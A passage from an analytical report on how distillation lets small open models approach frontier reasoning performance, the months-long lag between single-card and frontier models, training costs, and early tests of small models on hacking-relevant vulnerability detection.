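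Later results are mixed. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) supports DeepSeek's finding with far less data, namely R1's answers to 920 old AIME problems. But in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, a newer reinforcement-learning model built on the same Qwen base, beat a distilled model on average across three maths tests. Another reinforcement-learning model in that comparison did poorly, probably because its training questions were too easy. How well the training is designed seems to matter at least as much as whether it uses distillation or reinforcement learning.

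A small actor who can't get traces from a strong teacher therefore has an alternative. It takes more compute than training on traces, but 10²² FLOP is still hundreds of times less than pretraining a model like DeepSeek's requires.

### How few examples are enough

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of examples that would produce a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions and obtained a reasoning trace for each from one of Google's Gemini models. They removed badly formatted questions and any that two existing Qwen models could answer, which left 24,496. They then chose 1,000 questions across 50 subjects from this set and a few hand-picked sources, favouring questions with long traces.

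Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumes for similar chips, the run would cost about $14.

The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0, or from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. It solved two more when the software made it reason for longer at inference. When the model is about to stop, the software blocks the end marker and inserts the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work and correct a mistake. The benefit levels off after about six repetitions. With this method, the model's GPQA score was 59.6, up from 49.0 before training.

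The choice of examples mattered more than the number. When the team picked 1,000 questions at random, or selected them only for trace length or only for variety, AIME scores fell by around 30% on average. Training on all 59,000 gave little improvement over the chosen 1,000. Only 53.6% of the traces in the final set ended in a correct answer, so the student seems to have learned how to work through problems more than the solutions to particular ones.

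*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also interprets the result this way, describing the reasoning ability as "latent in pretrained weights". If that is right, the $14 paid to bring out an ability that Alibaba had already paid to train into the starting model, so it is a poor guide to the cost of adding an ability that the starting model lacks.

The s1 model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition maths but trailed it by almost 14 points on GPQA. On AIME, it was well behind DeepSeek's student model of the same size, which was trained on 800 times as many examples. Muennighoff and colleagues soon made a better version, s1.1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1. A developer who loses access to one teacher can switch to another in the same way.

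### When long traces are worth the compute

A student trained on long reasoning traces takes more compute to train and to run than one trained on short answers. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, asked whether a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on reasoning traces or on a larger student that learns from short answers.

They used a single teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which can answer with its reasoning on or off. It answered 1.3 million general questions and 300,000 maths questions both ways, so the two sets of training data differed only in whether they included the reasoning. The team then trained Qwen students of five sizes on each set and tested them on 18 benchmarks. On open-ended maths questions, students trained on the general questions had these average scores:

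| Student's parameters | Trained on short answers | Trained on reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 |

Students of the same size did much better when trained on reasoning traces than on short answers. The 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces beat the 14-billion-parameter student trained without them. But the traces were 5 to 20 times as long as the short answers, and at equal compute, larger students trained on short answers usually did better. Traces were worth the extra compute only for students with about 7 billion parameters or more, and only on open-ended rather than multiple-choice questions. Even then, a training set with 25% to 50% reasoning data, placed after the short answers, gave most of the improvement.

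Small student models also reasoned inefficiently. Their reasoning traces were up to twice as long for wrong answers as for right ones, often because the models restated the problem or followed dead ends.

The equal-compute comparison is the relevant one for a company serving millions of users. A home user is limited mainly by memory, so the table above is more relevant to them, and it shows better results with reasoning traces at every size.

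### The strongest small models of 2026

Two open models have since far surpassed the scores of early 2025. Their developers still relied on distillation, but they used much more data and followed it with several rounds of reinforcement learning.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, that needs about 15 GB at 4 bits. It reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (35 points out of 42), the International Olympiad in Informatics, and the world finals of the ICPC programming contest. Only one open-weight model, with 671 billion parameters, had done this before.

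NVIDIA fine-tuned the model on more than 25 million examples. Most of the traces came from open-weight teachers, mainly DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, so no company could have cut off access to them. Only about 4,000 of the examples teach the model to refuse unsafe requests, and anyone repeating the recipe could easily leave them out.

Partway through the reinforcement learning, NVIDIA added a different kind of distillation, called on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answer, and the training program calculates a score for each token:

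score = log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token)

A token's score is positive when the teacher assigned it a higher probability than the student did, and training then raises the student's probability for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a single score to a whole answer. Scoring every token gives the student much more to learn from, so it needs fewer steps. On the harder prompts of a chat benchmark, this method raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while reinforcement learning from human feedback reached only 80.7 after 160. The teachers were earlier versions of the same model, each the best at one kind of task.

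*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a far smaller model, which the team's company, Sina Weibo, released in June 2026. It has 3 billion parameters and would take up about 1.5 GB at 4 bits, small enough for a phone. The team started from a Qwen coding model, created new questions by rewriting existing ones, and collected several traces for each from unnamed teachers. They filtered out incorrect traces and trained the student on the rest. They then trained it again on only the hard questions, meaning those that had traces of at least 5,000 tokens and that their previous model got wrong at least three times out of four.

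In the reinforcement learning that followed, the researchers gave the most weight to questions the student answered correctly about half the time, because a question it always or never solves teaches it almost nothing. They then trained the student on its own best reasoning from the various stages. A last round of reinforcement learning made it better at following detailed instructions.

The best of DeepSeek's students scored 72.6 on AIME 2024. On AIME 2026, VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 90.9. On LiveCodeBench, VibeThinker-3B scored 80.2 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 87.2, compared with 57.2 in early 2025. These comparisons are rough because the exams and problem sets change from year to year, but the improvement is much too large for those changes to explain.

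Memorised test questions might explain some of the model's performance. Xu and colleagues removed overlaps with the benchmarks from their training data. They also tested the model on LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, which were probably too recent to have been in that data, and LeetCode accepted 96.1% of its solutions. On 400 olympiad-level maths problems, the model scored 76.4, while GLM-5, with about 250 times as many parameters, scored 82.5.

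### Whether a teacher can be too strong

VibeThinker-3B is a surprise in light of earlier experiments, several of which found that very small students learn badly from very strong teachers. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 maths problems. Some learned from long reasoning traces and others from short ones. For the Qwen students, long traces changed the average score, relative to short traces, by these amounts:

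| Student's parameters | Effect of long traces (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −4.7 |
| 1.5 billion | −7.1 |
| 3 billion | −3.1 |
| 7 billion | +1.7 |
| 14 billion | +4.9 |
| 32 billion | +13.7 |

The teacher's size had a similar but weaker effect. The smallest Qwen student did 3.5 points better with a 3-billion-parameter teacher than with a 72-billion-parameter one, but the difference disappeared for the 3-billion-parameter student. Li and colleagues also found that mixing long and short traces was an easy remedy. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when one in five examples had a long trace, compared with 43.4 for short traces alone and 40.3 for long ones alone.

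Researchers at Apple found the same pattern, known as the capacity gap, when they trained students from scratch (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, *Distillation Scaling Laws*, 2025). They used teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of text. Each student learned from its teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The researchers measured cross-entropy, which is lower the better a model predicts text. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's cross-entropy from the student's size, the amount of distillation data and the teacher's cross-entropy. The teacher's size and training data mattered only through their effect on the teacher's cross-entropy.

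Busbridge and colleagues found that better teachers produced better students up to a point, then worse ones. As the teacher improved, its predictions became harder for the student to match. They also found that distillation got a small model to a given quality sooner than ordinary training, but did not raise the best quality it could reach with enough data and compute. They studied general text prediction, so the result may not carry over to reasoning traces.

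Kajitsuka and colleagues doubt that the capacity gap matters much in practice. They repeated Li and colleagues' experiments but also tested the students before distillation, which the original experiments had not done. In most cases, distillation had made the students worse. The Qwen students were already good at maths, so the experiments had mostly compared how much distillation harmed them.

For a fairer test, they took a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles and chose 15 tasks on which teachers outscored students by more than 30 points. They also trained students on every problem their teacher had solved, whereas Li and colleagues had used only problems that both teachers solved. Distillation now helped in most cases. Signs of a capacity gap appeared in 8 of the 11 usable comparisons between large and small teachers, but in only 2 of 10 between long and short traces. When one teacher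 was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's. Most of these results come from single training runs and small test sets, so individual comparisons may be noise.

Naive copying still often fails. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites work in which small students got sharply worse after training on even a small set of long traces, and other work in which the strongest teacher did not produce the best student. But VibeThinker-3B learned from long traces on hard problems and did very well, probably because it had far more data, began with easier material and finished with reinforcement learning. Careful developers seem able to work around the capacity gap, at least in maths and programming. A gaming card can also run students of 14 or 32 billion parameters, which benefit from strong teachers anyway, so the gap is an even weaker barrier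 there.

### Facts and long tasks

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that students of ChatGPT copied its style but not its factual accuracy. Reasoning traces have made its pessimism about imitation out of date for maths and programming, but facts remain a weak point. Nemotron-Cascade 2 shows this well, because Yang and colleagues compared it with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of similar size from Alibaba:

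| Test | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad maths (IMO-AnswerBench) | 79.3 | 74.8 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 87.2 | 74.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 79.8 | 85.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 76.1 | 84.2 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 50.2 | 69.2 |
| Tasks in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 21.1 | 40.5 |

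On the knowledge gap, Xu and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning fits into few parameters because it relies on a small set of operations, such as searching, checking and correcting, that a model can reuse on any problem. Facts, on this view, take up more space because they have to be stored one by one. This would explain why their own model falls behind larger ones on GPQA, and why DeepSeek's smallest student did so much better at maths than at science. The evidence for the hypothesis so far is mostly this pattern of scores.

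Narrow training can also weaken a small model's other abilities. When Boizard and colleagues trained student models on maths traces only, the 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 8.2 on general open-ended questions, compared with 31.8 for one trained on short answers to the same maths questions. With 14 billion parameters, the drop was only 1.6 points.

Size alone doesn't explain the low scores on long tasks, since Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is about as small and does far better. Yang and colleagues conclude that their model needs more knowledge-heavy pretraining and more reinforcement learning on such tasks. Their recipe had already raised the Terminal-Bench score to 21.1, from 8.5 for an earlier NVIDIA model built on the same base. The weakness therefore comes partly from how NVIDIA trained this model, and it would be unwise to assume that small models will always have it.

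The maths results probably exaggerate how well distillation would work for biological weapons and, to a lesser extent, for hacking. Maths and programming are unusually good subjects for distillation because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to filter traces and run reinforcement learning. DeepSeek warns that reinforcement learning depends heavily on a reliable checker. A program can test whether a software attack works but not whether a laboratory procedure does, and laboratory work also requires a lot of specific knowledge. However, almost half of the traces that s1 was trained on were wrong, so a developer with no checker might still get useful results from plain imitation.

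### What distillation costs, and who has already paid

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a 32-billion-parameter student on 800,000 examples of 8,000 tokens each, or 6.4 billion tokens in total. By the rule of thumb for training compute, one pass takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

One H100 running at 30% of its peak speed would take about 48 days and cost around $2,300 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek's examples were shorter, but it trained on them two or three times, so its own 32-billion-parameter student took between 1.7 × 10²¹ and 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

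A gaming card could do 1.2 × 10²¹ operations in about six months, but it has far too little memory to adjust all the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues trained their larger student models with a method called LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and needs much less memory. Most small actors would probably rent chips, and a cloud provider is unlikely to notice an order of this size.

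Generating the traces with the teacher also takes compute. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so generating 6.4 billion tokens takes 2 × 37 × 10⁹ × 6.4 × 10⁹, or about 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This doesn't count the answers that the developer throws away. DeepSeek reports that creating its training examples took 5,000 chip-hours, worth $10,000.

Training the teacher took far more compute. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the report, states that R1's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The reinforcement learning that turned the base model into R1 took another 142,000 chip-hours, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. The student's starting model also took compute to train. A 32-billion-parameter model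 trained on as much text as DeepSeek's would take 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Step | FLOP | Compared with fine-tuning the student |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the teacher | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,700 times |
| Teacher's reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10²³ | 120 times |
| Pretraining the student's starting model | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,300 times |
| Generating the traces | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.4 times |
| Fine-tuning the student, one pass | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1 |

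The person doing the distilling has to supply only the amounts in the last two rows, which together make up about 1/3,700 of the total.

Distillation adds about 0.03% to the compute used to train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, because the distilled model is the ordinary model with some extra training. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, calculate that distilling a model of this size takes over 2,000 times less compute than training its ordinary counterpart. The main problem with this comparison is that it leaves out the compute already used to train the ordinary model. Two of the inputs are also wrong. The calculation assumes 750 tokens per example, when DeepSeek's average was 5,355, and it counts all of the teacher's parameters instead of only the active ones. These errors offset each other, and with DeepSeek's figures the ratio for one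 pass is about 3,300.

Busbridge and colleagues recommend training a student model directly if a developer would otherwise have to train a teacher just to produce that one student. Distillation saves compute only when the teacher already exists or has other uses.

Small actors are in that position because companies have released both strong teachers and good starting models. Some traces are public too. NVIDIA published the training examples for Nemotron-Cascade 2, and Muennighoff and colleagues published theirs, so other developers can use these instead of generating their own. Companies can try to stop outsiders from distilling their closed models, and a law can count a teacher's compute towards its student's, but people would still have the open-weight teachers they have already downloaded.

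Epoch AI points out that distillation alone doesn't produce higher capabilities. DeepSeek similarly concludes that further advances may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Both take large numbers of chips, so compute controls can still affect future teacher models.

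## Measurements: how soon frontier performance runs on a home computer

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best model that fits on one gaming card usually matches the world's best model from six months to a year earlier on standard tests. For newer models, the lag ranges from 5 to 14 months, depending on the test. The lag in practical ability is probably longer, because developers tune open models to well-known tests, and these models do worse on tests their developers haven't seen.

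### Epoch AI's study of gaming cards

Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI first estimated how large a model each of NVIDIA's top gaming cards could hold. They assumed that with 4-bit quantization a model needs about 0.54 bytes per parameter, plus 7 GB for data about a text of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for the software. That left room for about 28 billion parameters on the 24 GB RTX 4090 and about 40 billion on its 32 GB successor, the RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500.

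Somala and Emberson compared the best open models within these limits with the best models of any kind on four measures: GPQA Diamond; MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning; LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers; and the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On each measure, they fitted one straight line to the top scores of small open models over time and another to those of frontier models. The lag was the average distance between the lines, in months.

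| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG released in July 2025, is a typical case. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, 82% on MMLU-Pro and 51 on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's o1, released seven months earlier, had scored 75%, 84% and 52.

The three shorter lags are similar partly because the Intelligence Index included the other two tests at the time. LM Arena, a more independent check, gives the longest lag. But small models were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena, compared with 80 for frontier models, so by mid-2025 their lag was probably below the 12-month average.

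The limit of 40 billion parameters is generous for reasoning models. Somala and Emberson note that these can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take about 16 GB of memory instead of 7. By their formula, the RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters, although newer models such as Qwen3.8-27B store less data per token. A user who accepts slower answers can run a larger model by keeping part of it in the computer's main memory, which Somala and Emberson think would shorten the lag modestly.

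### Single-card models in 2026

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists the group's research through October 2026 and includes no newer version of this study. Other published scores allow a rough update.

Epoch AI also rates models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, much as Ho and colleagues did. In its May 2026 data, the hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters released in February 2026, scores 144.9. That is above Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released a year before it, but below OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released ten months before it. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Alibaba Cloud serves as qwen3.6-flash, scored 145.2 in April, still between those two models, so its lag was 12 to 14 months. These scores are imprecise, however, and Epoch AI's range for the February model, 141 to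 151, includes the score of GPT-5, which was only six and a half months older.

Small models look better on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compares two of them with GPT-5 in April. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 set to low reasoning, and Qwen3.5-27B matched GPT-5 set to medium. GPT-5 also has a high setting, so neither model had quite reached the frontier of August 2025.

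Qwen3.8-27B got closer, scoring 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). That was one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. GLM-5.2 had drawn level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in June, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 came out (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). So Qwen3.8-27B was roughly level with a frontier model released between five and six months before it, but 11 points below August's leader, Claude Opus 5, which scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

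| Single-card model | Released | Measure | Earlier model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | Intelligence Index | o1 | 7 months |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 2026 | ECI | Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | 10–12 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | Intelligence Index | GPT-5, low setting | 8 months |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | ECI | Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | 12–14 months |
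| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 5–6 months |

The choice of measure matters as much here as the choice of model, so the last column does not establish a trend.

Two models with the same overall score can also have different strengths. On an Artificial Analysis test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, GPT-5 scored −10 at both settings, while Qwen3.5-27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored −30. The small models made up for this on other tests. Gemma 4 31B solved 36% of a set of difficult tasks in a computer terminal, while GPT-5 at its low setting solved 27%. Harmful uses that depend on specialist facts may therefore become possible on home computers later than the overall scores suggest, and those that depend on operating a computer may become possible sooner.

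Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5 of its index, which has harder tests. Version 5 scores cannot be compared with earlier ones, but they can be used to compare the current small models with each other.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Intelligence Index, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31 billion | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 27 billion | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 2026 | 26 billion | 20 |
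| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | 35 billion (57 billion with extras) | 25 |

The first score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B* page and the other three from 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Qwen4 release. The same report gives 28 for GPT-6 Luna, a proprietary OpenAI model weaker than the company's flagship. Small models have improved very quickly on these tests, and the best of them scores six times as high as one that was near the top of its class eight months ago.

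The newest model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, also shows that a parameter limit is a crude guide to what runs at home. Besides its 35 billion ordinary parameters, it has 20 billion in a lookup table for short token sequences and 2 billion in a module that predicts several tokens ahead. *Bemutatkozott az Alibaba Qwen4-35B-A3B AI modellje* (2026), an article on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz, puts the 4-bit version at 32 GB, which would fill the memory of the best gaming card. But the software can leave the lookup table on disk, and a 3-bit version runs on a machine with 18 GB of memory. Counting all 57 billion parameters would put the model well over Epoch AI's limit, even though a home user can run it.

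### Open-weight models of any size

People discussing open models often cite a much shorter lag of three or four months, which is for the best open-weight models of any size. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that these models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and 8 points.

To get the newer figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day of the period and looked for the most recent date when the frontier was not significantly better than that model. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It used a lenient standard, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher raises the lag to six months.

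Models that run on a single graphics card are further behind. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released less than a week before Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came out, scored almost 12 points higher than the small model.

The best open models need server hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro takes up about 850 GB, as much memory as 27 of the best gaming cards combined. Inkling, the large open model from Thinking Machines, has about a trillion parameters according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, so its parameters alone would need 16 cards. Anyone can download these models, but most small actors would have to rent a server to run them at a reasonable speed. The cloud provider could in principle notice or turn away a dangerous customer.

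That option disappears once a single-card model reaches the same level. On the ECI, this seems to happen at least half a year after the first open model reaches that level. It can be much quicker on the Intelligence Index, where Qwen3.8-27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 after two months.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

Many small actors will rent a model instead of running one at home, and for them the price matters more than memory. Gundlach and colleagues tracked it from April 2024 to late 2025 in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged per token. This gives the cost of the whole test, which is a fairer measure than the price per token because reasoning models use so many more tokens. They then fitted this equation:

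ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is the date in years, and the logit function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly change in the log price of models with the same score, so their price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

For graduate-level science and competition maths, the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. A job that cost $1,000 would cost $100 to $200 a year later and $10 to $40 the year after. These figures cover only models that gave the best performance for their price when they appeared. Among all models, prices fell almost half as fast. The price of reaching the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 31 a year, and the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. For fixing real software, Gundlach and colleagues had just 21 data points,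 too few to be confident that the price had fallen at all.

The raw figure reflects several causes, including cheaper chips and competition between companies. Gundlach and colleagues adjust for both to get the threefold yearly gain in computing efficiency described earlier.

Falling prices mostly affect who can use a capability at scale. At these rates, a small actor with a fixed budget can buy 25 to 100 times as much work of the same quality after two years, as long as a cloud provider will sell it. A lower rental price doesn't mean a model will fit on a home computer, because a mixture-of-experts model can be cheap to run and still need far more memory than a home computer has.

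### Tuned and saturated benchmarks

Somala and Emberson warn that developers tend to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, which would make the true lag in everyday use a little longer than the one they measured. A developer can do this deliberately, by choosing whatever training data raises the score, or accidentally, when test questions end up in the training data. In both cases, the score rises more than the ability it is supposed to measure.

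The best estimate of how much this matters comes from comparing public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't download. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), written by the team behind a private test called WeirdML, does this for 17 benchmarks. The team set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time from when a closed model first passed each threshold to when an open model did. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. By both measures, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

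The private figure may be too high. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private tests, FrontierMath, and running another, ARC-AGI, involves sending its questions to the closed models' developers. The team also relied on outside companies to host the open models, which these companies sometimes run badly. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of the decisions about which data points to keep, though the team overruled some. On the other hand, developers train on the kinds of task that make good benchmarks, public or private, so the team suspects that the gap on real work is larger than even the private figure.

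The comparison covers open models of any size. If single-card models also gain about four months from tuning, Epoch AI's range of 6 to 12 months would become 10 to 16 months.

One older result makes the difference very clear. By the measures in Epoch AI's study, EXAONE 4.0 32B was nearly level with o1 after seven months. On WeirdML, which asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems by writing code, no open model of any size had caught up with o1 eleven months after its preview version came out, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

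Tests also saturate. When the best models approach the maximum score, weaker ones seem to be close behind. In July 2025, EXAONE 4.0 32B trailed xAI's Grok 4 by only 5 points on MMLU-Pro (82 against 87) but by 17 on the broader Intelligence Index (51 against 68). VentureBeat reports that Artificial Analysis later dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench from the index. Developers of distilled models rely heavily on tests like these to show how good their models are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a general problem of AI models outpacing the evaluations meant to measure them.

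### Long tasks and real work

Most harmful projects involve many steps, so long tasks are a better guide to misuse than exam questions. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index includes several tests with long tasks. In one, according to Artificial Analysis's account of its methods, the model works on simulated business projects that last several weeks. It must find what it needs among thousands of files and can take up to 500 steps per task. Another test uses a private set of 657 office jobs, and the model gets no credit for a job if it breaks something while doing it.

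Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 in August and scores 20 on this version of the index. The harder tests lower the scores of large models too, so the drop alone doesn't show that small models are worse at long tasks. The index does show how much small models depend on extended reasoning. In Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, Qwen3.8-27B scores 10 with reasoning turned off, 16 at low effort and 20 at the highest effort, where it averages 27 minutes per task.

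Vending-Bench 2 offers a more direct comparison. In it, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period and is scored on the money it ends up with. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists the small model at $463 and the best model at $16,843, or 36 times as much. Some of that difference may be due to age, since the small model dates from February 2026 and the best one may be much newer. An Alibaba open-weight model from July 2025, apparently the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, finished with −$11, so size isn't the whole explanation.

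Evidence from everyday work is mostly anecdotal. One reader who commented on *How far behind are open models?* uses both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B for programming, and finds that the small Qwen model handles a lot of routine work well but needs close supervision. A novice attempting something dangerous probably can't provide the supervision that an expert can, yet novices are the people whose abilities a model would increase the most.

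On the specialised tests Epoch AI has run, open models of any size trail the frontier by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and by six to seven months at hacking. Both lags are longer than the four-month lag on Epoch's general index.

### A steady lag can be a growing gap

A lag in months doesn't say how much weaker the small model is. That also depends on how fast the frontier is moving:

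gap in ability ≈ lag × yearly gain at the frontier

GPT-5 had an ECI score of 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro had 159 the following April, a gain of about 13 points a year. The highest score Epoch AI lists as of late 2026 is 173, so the frontier has risen at a rate of more than 20 points a year since April. Epoch AI recalculates the scale from time to time, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score has hardly changed, so the comparison should be roughly valid. If single-card models had stayed exactly 12 months behind the frontier, their deficit would have grown from about 12 points in April to about 19 by late 2026, even though they would have been improving as fast as the frontier had a year earlier.

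Whether the lag in months or the gap in points matters more depends on the danger. Fogelson and colleagues describe dangers that arise once a model reaches a fixed level of capability. For these, the lag is the time available to prepare, and a wider gap gives no protection. Where attackers with small models face defenders with frontier models, the growing gap helps the defenders, provided they use the better models.

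All these lags start on the day a company releases a frontier model. Epoch AI points out that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so a capability may exist for months before the lag starts.

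## Tests of dangerous abilities in small and open models

Regulators worry mainly about models that can hack or help someone make a biological weapon, and high scores in maths or office work don't prove that a small model can do either. Direct tests are more conclusive for hacking than for biology. Models that fit on one gaming graphics card can spot some serious software flaws, especially if they are shown the right piece of code. The open models that have turned flaws into working attacks are much larger and need servers.

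### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. This restriction gives them little extra time if small open models can do the same work.

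The security company AISLE tested that within two days. According to *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, the company took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, cut out the relevant function (a short, self-contained piece of code) and asked small, cheap or open models whether it was secure. Each model got one question and no tools. Fort concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model itself. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because it sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws that works with models from several companies.

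Anthropic's most prominent example was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an outsider take complete control of some machines. All eight models that AISLE tested found it, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which has 20 billion parameters and uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token. The models did much worse with a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a similar operating system. Fort's grades for their explanations ranged from A+ to F.

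A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after its developers had corrected it. AISLE ran six of the models on the corrected version three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. (The table also includes a single run of Gemma 4 31B.)

| Model | Parameters | Fits a 32 GB card at 4 bits? | Runs that recognised the corrected FreeBSD code as safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
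|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20 billion | Yes | 0 of 3 | C |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | Yes | 2 of 3 | F |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 120 billion | No | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | No | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | No | 0 of 3 | A− |

None of the three models that fit on a gaming card fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Gemma 4 31B came closest, describing the crash but not its cause. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the danger of the FreeBSD flaw but labeled the OpenBSD code robust. Of the two other models in the test, Codestral 2508 got a D and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite got a C+.

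GPT-OSS-120b was the only model to succeed at everything in the table. The "No" in its row is a little misleading, because a gaming computer with 64 GB of ordinary memory could probably run it at a usable speed. At 4 bits its parameters take up 60 GB, but it uses only 5.1 billion of them (about 2.6 GB) for each token.

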